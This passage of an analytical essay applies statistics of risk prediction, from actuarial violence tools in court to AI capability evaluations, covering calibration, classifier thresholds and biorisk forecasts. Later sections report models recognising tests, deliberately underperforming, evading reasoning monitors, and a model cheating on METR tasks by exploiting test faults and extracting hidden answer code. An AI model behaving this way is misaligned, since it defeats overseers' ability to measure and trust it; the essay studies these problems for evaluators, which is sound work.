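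The story is a counterexample to the claim that group data are useless for single decisions. But it oversimplifies the rest of the problem, because the next penny certainly comes from the jar that the sisters have been sampling, while nobody drew Jones at random from the VRAG's Canadian sample. Mossman accepts this limit. He also agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting, which is a moral or legal objection that better statistics would not remove.

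### Group evidence in court

The argument soon influenced legal practice. Hart and Cooke questioned whether American courts should admit actuarial estimates, and Cooke (2010) discussed the tools for an audience of Scottish lawyers in *More prejudicial than probative?*. Mossman cites two experts who, persuaded by Hart and Cooke, advised evaluators not to report individual risk estimates.

Some judges had reached a similar position on other grounds. Slobogin describes courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana that excluded evidence of group risk because it was not "individualized" or "particularized". In a 1994 dissent, a Minnesota judge called statistics about other people's violence irrelevant.

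The US Supreme Court considered a related question in Diaz v. United States (2024). An expert had testified that most couriers who take drugs across the border know the drugs are in the car. A federal rule bars experts from giving an opinion about whether the defendant had the mental state the crime requires. The majority held that testimony about most couriers was not "about" the defendant's mental state, so the rule did not exclude it. Justice Gorsuch asked in dissent how the testimony could then be relevant to a trial about what one defendant knew.

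Slobogin thinks the majority had the better argument. He distinguishes diagnostic testimony, which describes how the defendant has behaved, from framework testimony, which describes people like the defendant. Experts on eyewitness error or the symptoms of schizophrenia also rely on studies of other people. Without such evidence, judges and jurors would fall back on their own generalisations, which may be worse.

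This answers Gorsuch's objection, because evidence can be relevant without being conclusive. If most couriers know they are carrying drugs, this one is more likely to have known, just as someone in a category with a 35% rate of violence is more likely to be violent than someone in a category with an 8% rate. But Diaz concerned a defendant's knowledge at the time of the crime, so it doesn't settle when courts should admit predictions of violence. It also doesn't settle which group an expert should use.

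### Choosing the group

Jones belongs to many groups. He is in VRAG category 5, but he may also be 62 years old, recently sober and living in Switzerland, and each of these groups could have a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Narrower groups resemble Jones more closely but contain fewer people. Suppose 12 of the 116 people in category 5 also match his age and drinking history, and 4 of those 12 reoffended. The rate is 33%, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 61%. Unlike the width of the interval in the n = 1 calculation, this width is justified, because there are few comparable people. Matching on more details eventually leaves only Jones in the group.

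Dawid (2018) shows in *On Individual Risk* that the problem remains even with unlimited data. He asks how likely a student called Karl is to fail a statistics exam. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Karl fails 10% of all his exams, 40% of students fail statistics, and Karl fails 25% of his repeated attempts at statistics. Each figure is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only that figure. The 25% seems closest to Karl's own risk, but only if his chances stay the same on every attempt. If each failure damages his confidence and each pass improves it, his long-run rate depends partly on luck in the early attempts and may be a poor estimate of his risk on the first.

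Dawid concludes that a risk is always relative to the information used to assess it. If a forecaster knows only someone's VRAG category, the right forecast is the actual reoffending rate in that category. With more information, the forecasts for people in category 5 should differ from one another, while their average stays the same.

This also suggests a way to judge forecasts without knowing anyone's true risk. Dawid proposes comparing them with outcomes in many subsets, chosen using the information the forecaster had. For example, if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but fails badly on the odd-numbered days. Dawid proves that two forecasters who use the same information and pass every such test must agree in the long run. The theorem does not determine the probability for any single day or person, and no forecasting method is guaranteed to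 pass every test.

#### Omitted facts

The VRAG uses twelve items and leaves out much that could matter. If an illness has left Jones unable to move, an evaluator should not give the court the rate for his category without mentioning the illness. Adjustments for less extreme circumstances are harder to justify. Hart and colleagues found no evidence that professionals improve actuarial estimates by adjusting them. Mossman accepts that other factors may matter but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to adjust the estimate.

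Dawid notes that courts may reasonably choose to use less information. A forecast based on a few standard facts is less specific to Jones than one based on his whole life story, but researchers can check it much more easily against the outcomes of many other people.

#### Other populations

A rate from one population may be wrong for another. The VRAG's Canadian group interval for category 5 was 27% to 44%, but in the Zurich study only 15% of the men in that category reoffended violently. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so a larger Canadian sample would have narrowed it without bringing it closer to the Swiss result.

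Slobogin argues that an expert's sample should "fit" the defendant in characteristics such as age, diagnosis, type of past violence, treatment and country. No sample will match on everything, so courts have to decide which differences matter. The period the rates cover must match too, and even specialists can disagree about what it is. Hart and colleagues describe the VRAG rates as covering ten years, while Mossman describes them as covering seven, the period used in Zurich.

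### A model that can repeat the test

Nobody can release the same prisoner a thousand times and count how often he reoffends, but testers can do something similar with an AI model. If each run starts from the same saved version, with the same prompt, tools and budget and no memory of earlier runs, then earlier runs don't affect later ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for its success rate. With 300 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval would narrow to 27% to 33%.

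This interval describes the model itself, because all the data come from that model. Imrey and Dawid say this kind of estimate is impossible for violent reoffending. In Slobogin's terms, the runs are closer to diagnostic evidence than to framework evidence.

Repeated runs can also show how a model's success rate varies between tasks. With one attempt per software flaw, testers cannot tell whether a model with a 50% success rate always exploits the same half of the flaws, just as a single follow-up cannot separate Imrey and Dawid's two populations. Five attempts per flaw would usually be enough to tell.

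The estimate still applies only to the task and conditions tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a million test runs would be the wrong reference class for predicting its behaviour in use. An attacker who learns from each failure, or a model that keeps notes between attempts, also breaks the assumption that every run has the same chance of success.

#### One deployment

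A developer releases a particular model only once. Some outcomes are frequent enough to count, such as refusals of a certain type of request. Whether the release leads to a serious attack also depends on who uses the model, what they want, how well the safeguards hold and how the targets defend themselves. The developer cannot repeat the release under the same conditions, and past releases involved different models, users and defences.

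Releasing a model also differs from making decisions about many defendants. If a court uses a well-calibrated tool, some people in category 5 will be more dangerous than the tool suggests and others less, and these errors partly cancel out. All copies of a model share the same abilities, so if testers have underestimated the model's success rate on an attack, they have underestimated it for everyone who tries.

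This makes uncertainty about the rate more important than it was in Mary's single bet. The best estimate of the rate is enough to give the chance of success in one attempt, but the chance of at least one success in ten also depends on how uncertain that estimate is. If the rate is exactly 30% and the attempts are independent, that chance is 97%. If the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the average is still 30%, but the chance falls to about 83%.

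#### One rare catastrophe

There may be almost no catastrophes to count. In GovAI's model, AI assistance might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the annual probability stayed constant, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 99% at the lower figure and 94% at the higher one, so a decade without one would barely help anyone decide which figure was right.

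Mossman's argument still applies, since a government can use an uncertain probability to decide how much to spend on prevention. But his sisters could check their prices against hundreds of draws. For a rare catastrophe, evaluators can check some of the inputs, such as how often novices complete a laboratory task, and examine how well the forecasters have predicted more common events. Neither check shows directly whether 0.6% is right.

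#### A new model judged by older ones

The 153 novices in the laboratory trial used older models, so applying the trial's result to a 2026 model means relying on framework evidence. The new model's reference class could be earlier models from the same developer, models with similar benchmark scores, or models with similar tools and safeguards. The estimated uplift may depend on which of these groups is chosen.

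Treating the new model as a typical member of any of these groups is risky because developers build new models to be more capable. A trend can help, as it helped Kathy, but she had already sampled the jars whose contents she was estimating. A model more capable than any before it is more like a tenth, unsampled jar. The other nine jars support a guess about its contents, but that guess depends on the trend continuing, and only draws from the tenth jar can test it.

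## Whether AI test results predict outcomes

Calculating an AUC requires a score for each case and a record of which cases had the outcome. Checking calibration requires the same record, but the scores must be probabilities. Follow-up studies of released prisoners can provide these data, but a capability score alone cannot. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 53.5% success rate on browser flaws is a single number for one model, with no record of a later outcome, so its AUC is undefined.

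Some AI research does meet the condition, but its cases differ from one study to the next.

| What the score predicts | One case | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model will succeed | A task | Stated probability of success | Solved or not |
| Whether a request is harmful | A request | Classifier's score | Expert's label |
| Whether a capability will appear | A forecasting question | Forecaster's probability or date | What happened |
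| Whether a release will lead to serious misuse | A released model | Result of a dangerous-capability evaluation | Serious misuse or none |

An AUC of 0.9 for detecting harmful requests is no evidence about the last row, which matters most for a claim about risk.

### Models that forecast their own success

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's confidence with its results on unsolved mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems because a solution already existed or the question was faulty as written.

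| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 (0%) |

The stated probabilities imply about 54 solutions, but the model found 9, so the ratio of expected to observed successes (E/O) is about 6.0. The Brier score was 0.35. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 10%, the actual success rate, would have scored 0.09.

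Khaitan and colleagues also give the expected calibration error, a common measure in AI research. It averages the gap between forecasts and results across bands, weighted by the number of cases in each:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |average forecast in band b − success rate in band b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b and N is the total. For the conjectures, the error is 0.51, or 51 percentage points.

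The ranking was better than the probabilities, with an AUC of 0.714, almost the same as the VRAG's in Zurich. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities were useful for choosing which problems to attempt, but nine successes are weak evidence for this. A further analysis covered 92 problems, counting five faulty questions as failures, and found an overall AUC of 0.718. The AUC was 0.730 among the lesser-known conjectures, where the model solved 8 of 46, and 0.167 among the better-known ones, where it solved 1 of 46.

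The AUC of 0.167 depends entirely on the one problem in that list that the model solved. The model had given itself a 50% chance of solving it, the lowest it could state. That problem tied with 15 failures and ranked below the other 30, so the AUC is 7.5/45. If the model had solved its top-rated problem instead, the AUC would have been close to 1.

The overall AUC is also uncertain, and the model's overconfidence is much better established than its ability to rank the problems. Two of the nine solutions share one argument and three share another. When the researchers resampled related problems together, the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random ranking. They also have no record of how much effort the model put into each problem. If it worked harder on those it rated highly, its ranking would look better than it was.

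#### When ranking and calibration disagree

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to state, at every step of a task, how likely they were to succeed in the end. On the same 300 questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B 66% of the time. But Gemini's estimates matched its actual results less closely, with a calibration error of 0.248 compared with 0.125 for Qwen.

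A model's forecasts can also be almost perfectly calibrated yet no better than chance at separating successes from failures. When Llama-3.1-8B attempted simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.293, meaning that higher confidence went with failure. Lin and colleagues then used the outcomes to recalibrate the forecasts, with a method that can make forecasts equal but cannot reverse their order. The result was close to a constant forecast of 11%, with a calibration error below 0.001 and an AUC of 0.498. Counting the steps taken so far gave an AUC of 0.768, because failing attempts ran longer.

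Averages over a whole task can also hide errors. Qwen2.5-32B understated its chances by 17 percentage points at the first step and overstated them by 32 points at the sixth. The later error would matter most to someone monitoring an agent, but the task-wide average of 0.125 doesn't show it.

#### One answer or the chance of success

These studies score a forecast against a single result. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, a forecast of 30% is exactly right, but its Brier score on one answer averages 0.21 because of luck. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, remove this luck by comparing the forecast with the model's success rate over many answers to the same question. They call the result capability calibration:

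capability Brier score = average single-answer Brier score − average of μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the model's true success rate on question i. The forecast of 30% now scores zero, as it should. This scoring suits dangerous-capability evaluations because someone may be able to try again.

Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three models on seven data sets. Asking a model for its confidence worked well for gpt-oss-20b and badly for Qwen3-8B. On a test of obscure facts, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.47 (lower is better), while random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored 0.31. Always stating the average success rate would score better than random numbers by at least 0.083. Recalibration improved Qwen3-8B's score to 0.03, but it required training examples with known answers, and an evaluator of a new dangerous capability may have few of those.

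### Classifiers and their thresholds

Developers use classifiers to block harmful requests, and researchers build others to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. Labelled examples provide the outcomes needed to calculate an AUC for both kinds. As with OxRec, the AUC does not show the error rates at the threshold in use.

Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 requests. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would be harmful. Yet the classifier's AUC would be about 0.995 if its scores for harmful and harmless requests followed bell curves with equal spread. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms and let more harmful requests through without changing the AUC.

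The threshold may also fail on new data. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) tested eleven systems that check whether generated text is faithful to its source. He set each system's threshold on some data sets and measured the system's accuracy on another. The system with the third-highest average AUC had the highest average accuracy, but the top three were within about a point and a half of each other on both measures, so the change in order may not mean much. The problem was clearer on one set of summaries, where a system with an AUC of 0.77 classified only 21% correctly because its threshold, set on other texts, was badly wrong for these.

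A report on a classifier should give the true and false positive rates at the threshold in use alongside the AUC, with the number of examples behind each rate. If none of 300 harmless requests triggers a flag, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is still about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. A detection rate measured on single requests may overstate how often the classifier stops a user, since a user whose request fails can rephrase it.

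Deliberate underperformance is harder to label because researchers can be certain of it mainly when they have instructed or trained a model to underperform. A detector that works on those models may have learned to recognise the instruction or training, so its error rates may not hold for a model that underperforms without being instructed or trained to.

### Forecasts of capability and uplift

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting that virology experts developed. The median respondent thought this would not happen until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language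 models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had already matched such a team, which means the median forecast was wrong by at least five years.

By contrast, forecasts of the laboratory trial with novices were too high. The forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group, but Hong and colleagues observed 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively.

Chance could explain the forecasting error for the internet group, because that group's 95% interval extends to 14.5%. It is a poor explanation of the error for the model group, whose interval ends at 12.6%. The forecast gain of 15 percentage points is also well above the interval for the difference, which ends at 6.9 points. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with a model's help. They may still have been right about the relative benefit, because their forecasts implied that models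 would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62.

Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, predicted the trial's results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. But one trial is a small test of forecasting skill, because all its results depend on the same participants and tasks.

The forecasts that matter most for policy are much harder to score. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the VCT. AI now matches them, but as with GovAI's estimate, a few years without such an epidemic would barely help show which rate is more accurate.

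After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They thought the risk would be twice as high if a future trial showed fivefold uplift. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, but this agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

#### Rare behaviour from small samples

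Testers may also need to forecast behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test. Yang and colleagues studied an easier version of this task, predicting whether a model would solve a maths problem at least once in 64 attempts. They trained a simple statistical model to estimate the AI model's success rate on each problem from its internal activity, without sampling answers. They scored the forecasts by squared error against the actual results.

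For Qwen3-8B, the typical prediction error was about 12 percentage points. It was about 39 points when predictions used only one answer per problem, because that method assumes that a model that fails once will fail all 64 attempts and that a model that succeeds once is certain to succeed. This supports estimating a probability of success for each task before extrapolating to many attempts.

These were ordinary maths problems, though. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, 100 samples have a 0.1% chance of containing it, while a service that answers a million similar requests would produce it about ten times. Any forecast from such a small sample depends on assumptions about how the rare cases relate to the common ones. Testers can check those assumptions by using 1,000 answers to predict how often the behaviour occurs, then measuring its frequency in a separate, much larger sample.

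### The Virology Capabilities Test as a proxy

Developers use the VCT as evidence about biological risk, so it matters whether a high score predicts that a model will help people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of their VCT scores, but found that using them did not detectably increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks.

The same kind of help makes a large difference on the VCT itself. Zhang and colleagues found that novices averaged 28% with models and 5% with only the internet. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, they averaged 41% and 10%. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a baseline that the headline figure of 4.16 times leaves out. But the uplift on the VCT did not carry over even to every other written test. On one that required long answers about virology, the group with models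 scored 53% and the internet group 58%, a difference that chance could explain.

Hong and colleagues suggest reasons for the gap between VCT results and laboratory results. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language, so each question already describes the problem as an expert would, whereas a novice at the bench has to work out that description alone. Some skills, such as telling whether cells look healthy, may also be easier to learn from a video than from text. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

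If the gap instead exists because the participants used the models poorly, the VCT might be a better guide to what trained users could achieve. The trial cannot show which explanation is correct.

One trial also cannot measure how strongly VCT scores correlate with laboratory uplift, because that would require several models with different scores, and Hong and colleagues deliberately used the best available. Their result shows that a high VCT score was not enough to produce a large benefit for novices in mid-2025. A low score might still be good evidence that a model would not help much, just as a tool with many false alarms can be good at identifying low-risk people.

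Some developers now state these limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the VCT does not directly assess laboratory execution, a model's willingness to help with harm, or improvement in a user's performance. The report also gives results only for questions without images, which leaves out 172 of the 279 questions. *FUSE* does not combine knowledge, resistance to misuse and severity of harm into one number, because the three have different units and none determines the others.

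#### Agreement with other tests

Two evaluations may agree without either predicting harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, which both test whether models comply with harmful requests. Part of this correlation reflects convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same thing agree. This gives some reassurance that the tests measure compliance, but establishing predictive validity requires comparing their scores with an outcome that neither test measures.

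Correlations between test scores may also weaken from one generation of models to the next. In the same audit, the correlation between capability and misalignment scores was −0.45 among the original 21 models and 0.07 among 19 newer ones. For all 40 together it was −0.16, with an interval that included the original estimate, so these data do not prove that the relationship changed.

### What incidents can show

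In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign. In 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems during tests. Each of these real outcomes shows that a certain kind of event can happen. A developer that had claimed its model could not contribute to such an event would have to withdraw the claim.

A report that describes one successful intrusion but not the number of attempts doesn't give a success rate. It is compatible with one success in 10 attempts, where the 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 2% to 40%, and with one in 10,000, where the interval is 0.002% to 0.06%.

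The number of attempts at misuse in the outside world is rarely known, since attackers do not report failures and some successes go unnoticed. A developer that monitors its users closely will find more incidents than one that does not, even if its models are no more dangerous. Popular models will also appear in more incidents because more people use them. Capable models are often popular, so test scores and incidents could be correlated even if capability made no difference.

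Incidents during tests are more informative in this respect, because the testers know how many runs they started. They can report how many runs had access to real systems, how many agents reached one, and how many in the same position did not. The resulting rate would apply to those test conditions but not to ordinary use, where agents have other goals, tools and restrictions.

An incident does not by itself show that an evaluation predicted anything. To show that, the developer would need to have stated the probability of such an incident beforehand, and the record would need to include models with similar scores that caused no incident. Finding after an attack that the model had scored highly is weak evidence, because most leading models score highly on at least one evaluation.

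### The missing follow-up study

A study like the one in Zurich would start with every model that a group of developers released over some period, including models with low scores. Before each release, evaluators would record the test results and the probability of a defined outcome, such as a confirmed attack within a year in which the model gave substantial help. Investigators who did not know the scores would then decide whether the outcome had occurred for each model. The researchers could report an AUC, an E/O ratio and a Brier score.

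A study of whether test results predict outcomes would have too few outcomes to analyze. The guidance cited in the sentencing review calls for at least 100 cases with the outcome. If 1 release in 20 led to serious misuse, researchers would need 2,000 releases to reach 100. Counting each attempted attack as a case would produce larger numbers, but every attempt with the same model would share the same test score, so a thousand attempts with five models would allow a comparison of only five scores.

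Safeguards would distort the results further. Suppose a developer's safeguards reduce a high-scoring model's chance of leading to serious misuse from 10% to 1%, while a low-scoring model released with few safeguards has a 2% chance. Across many such releases, the low-scoring models would lead to serious misuse more often, and the AUC would fall below 0.5 even though the evaluation had ranked the models' dangers correctly. Court-ordered therapy creates the same problem in studies of released offenders.

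Comparing versions of one model with different safeguards would help if similar people used each version. A difference in misuse between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could come from the safeguards or from the vetting of Mythos users.

Researchers also have little time to observe outcomes. The Zurich researchers followed people for seven years, while developers often replace a model within months. An attacker may switch to the new version during a project or use several companies' models at once, and investigators would have to decide which one to count. Models that anyone can download stay available for longer, but nobody can monitor all their users.

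#### Testing the links separately

Researchers could instead check individual steps between a test and harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a method for checking safe substitute tasks. Researchers would measure uplift on many substitutes and on the harmful task each one represents, calculate the correlation between the two, and examine whether more similar pairs give better predictions. The paper proposes a minimum correlation of 0.25.

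That minimum is low for a decision about catastrophic risk, because a correlation of 0.25 means that uplift on the substitute accounts for about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target. Correlation also ignores the size of the effect. A substitute that always showed half the true uplift would have a perfect correlation, although a calibration check would catch the error. The method also requires measuring uplift on the harmful tasks, which substitutes are meant to avoid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that realistic evaluations are often slow and expensive, and that some create security risks.

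A safer study could test whether VCT scores predict uplift on harmless laboratory work. Researchers might randomly assign novices to one of five models with widely different scores or to the internet alone. The study would need about 350 people per group, or 2,100 in total, to detect a doubling of the completion rate for the core tasks. A study of cell culture, where more people succeed, would need about 215 per group to detect a difference as large as the one in the 2025 trial. Either study would provide only five data points, one per model, for estimating the relationship between score and uplift.

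## Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

In late 2026, AISI tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100%. But Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. The interval is valid for the test AISI ran, but more runs with the same fault would not make it apply to the harder test AISI meant to run.

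A confidence interval covers the variation that testers would see if they repeated the same test under the same conditions. Jo and Wilson separate this random error from systematic shifts:

score = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

More runs average out only the last term. If the others add up to a fixed bias, the typical size of the total error is

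total error = √(standard error² + bias²)

At a success rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.46 with 10,000. If the estimate also has a bias of 10 points, the extra runs reduce the root-mean-square error only from 11 points to 10.

| Source of error | Usual effect on measured capability | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Tools, prompts, training and attempts, with scores at several budgets |
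| Evaluation awareness | Uncertain | How often the model mentioned being tested, with separate scores for those runs |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | What testers did to detect or overcome it |
| Leaked answers | Too high | A separate score on new, unpublished tasks |
| Cheating | Depends on the scoring rule | The estimate under each rule |
| Faulty tasks and graders | Either direction | How many passes and failures people checked, and what they found |
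| Ceilings | Too low for the best models | The share of tasks always solved, with time and cost per success |

### Weak elicitation

Two teams can get very different scores from the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6, so the two teams' scores for that model differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

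Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation was the reason. Differences in scoring or time limits could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, someone who saw only Anthropic's results would not have known that another team had more than doubled the older model's score.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, and later about 0.72 after allowing several attempts. Both figures may be correct, but the higher one is closer to what a user who can recognise the best of several outputs could achieve.

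Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. This is a sensible allowance for weak elicitation, but ten tries are too few to detect a 10% success rate reliably. Such a model would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and testers would need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

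Weak elicitation makes a single estimate too low, but it can bias a comparison in either direction. If testers give the newer of two models better tools, they will overstate the progress between them. Scores at several budgets help reveal weak elicitation. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, testers have not yet found the model's best performance.

### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

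Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor. The blogger thezvi adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the predecessor was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it. The new model was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so counting its remarks about awareness may miss many cases.

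A fall in the number of times a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this far less often than GPT-5.5. Forkast concludes that the model had learned not to reveal its awareness. That is possible, but the count would also fall if the model had recognised fewer tests.

If testers knew the share of runs in which a model recognised the test, a, they could set limits on the effect:

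overall success rate = a × rate in aware runs + (1 − a) × rate in other runs

If a model succeeds in 30% of all runs and recognises that it is being tested in 20.6% of them, its success rate in the other runs must be between 12% and 38%. The lower limit assumes that it succeeded in every run where it recognised the test, and the upper limit assumes that it failed in all of them. If including unspoken awareness raised the awareness rate to 70%, the limits would be 0% and 100%, so the overall rate would no longer narrow the range of possible success rates in runs where the model did not recognise the test.

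A model that recognises a test may still try its best, which would leave the result unchanged. It may also misjudge what the testers want. Forkast describes an Apollo test for deliberate underperformance in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation. In about 70% of the samples where it did so, the model was completely wrong about what the test measured, so its strategy did not suit the test.

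Deliberate underperformance lowers measured capability by an unknown amount, because testers have no best-effort score for comparison. An unexpected drop between models is only weak evidence of it. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on biology tests for OpenAI's High threshold, which made thezvi worry that the model might be underperforming deliberately. Chance or changes in how the model handles sensitive requests could also explain a small drop.

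One countermeasure is to train the model further on examples of good performance. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can provide examples, such as known software flaws. It is less useful for skills that exceed what people can demonstrate.

### Leaked answers

A model may have seen a test's answers in its training data. In a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model can solve such a problem by recalling the published fix, so its score is a poor predictor of how well it would solve new software problems.

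If the model gets every leaked question right, its success rate on the remaining questions is

rate on other questions = (score − leaked share)/(1 − leaked share)

If a model scores 60% on a test where a fifth of the answers had leaked, and it got all of those right, it scored 50% on the rest. Testers rarely know what share leaked, so testing with new, unpublished questions is more informative than this correction. Leaks are less likely to affect results on Zero Energy, because AISI built the network recently, planted no solution and ran the tests without internet access.

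Whether a leak matters also depends on what the score is used to claim. A model that has memorised dangerous instructions can give them to a user even if it could not have worked them out, so its correct answer is good evidence of the information it could supply, though misleading about its reasoning.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same test software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to improve the result. For example, some of the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

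METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of about 24. The first interval ends at 40 hours, so it contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for random variation in the tasks and runs, but it assumes a fixed scoring rule.

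Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated depends on an assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Counting those runs as failures assumes the model would have failed every time, which probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time, which probably overstates its ability. Dropping them assumes the honest runs are representative, which would be wrong if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

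METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a claim about ordinary software work. The same runs would count differently in a claim about computer attacks, where finding and exploiting a weakness is part of the skill. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would provide evidence that no scoring rule can. The amount of cheating may also depend on the prompts and task wording, so a rerun should record both.

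### Faulty tasks and graders

The grader may be wrong even when the model doesn't cheat. In the same audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI chose problems with many failures, that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score at most about 84%. A model that scored well above that might be recalling the exact fixes the tests were written to accept.

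Mathematics benchmarks have had similar errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI's update to its set of very difficult problems, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. When the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, and the confidence interval is calculated as if that failure were real.

Testers can estimate the effect by having people check a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures:

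corrected rate = pass rate × share of passes that are genuine + failure rate × share of failures that are in fact correct

If a model is scored as passing 60% of tasks, but 5% of the checked passes should have failed and 20% of the checked failures should have passed, the corrected pass rate is 65%. Checking only the failures would give 68%, because the mistaken passes would still be counted.

False passes distort results more when a model gets many attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, a model with no ability has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts. Any success that supports an important claim therefore needs checking by hand.

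#### Errors in the measure of difficulty

The human completion times used to calculate time horizons can also be wrong. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and uses an estimate for tasks that nobody completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for errors in these times.

Including the uncertainty in human completion times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

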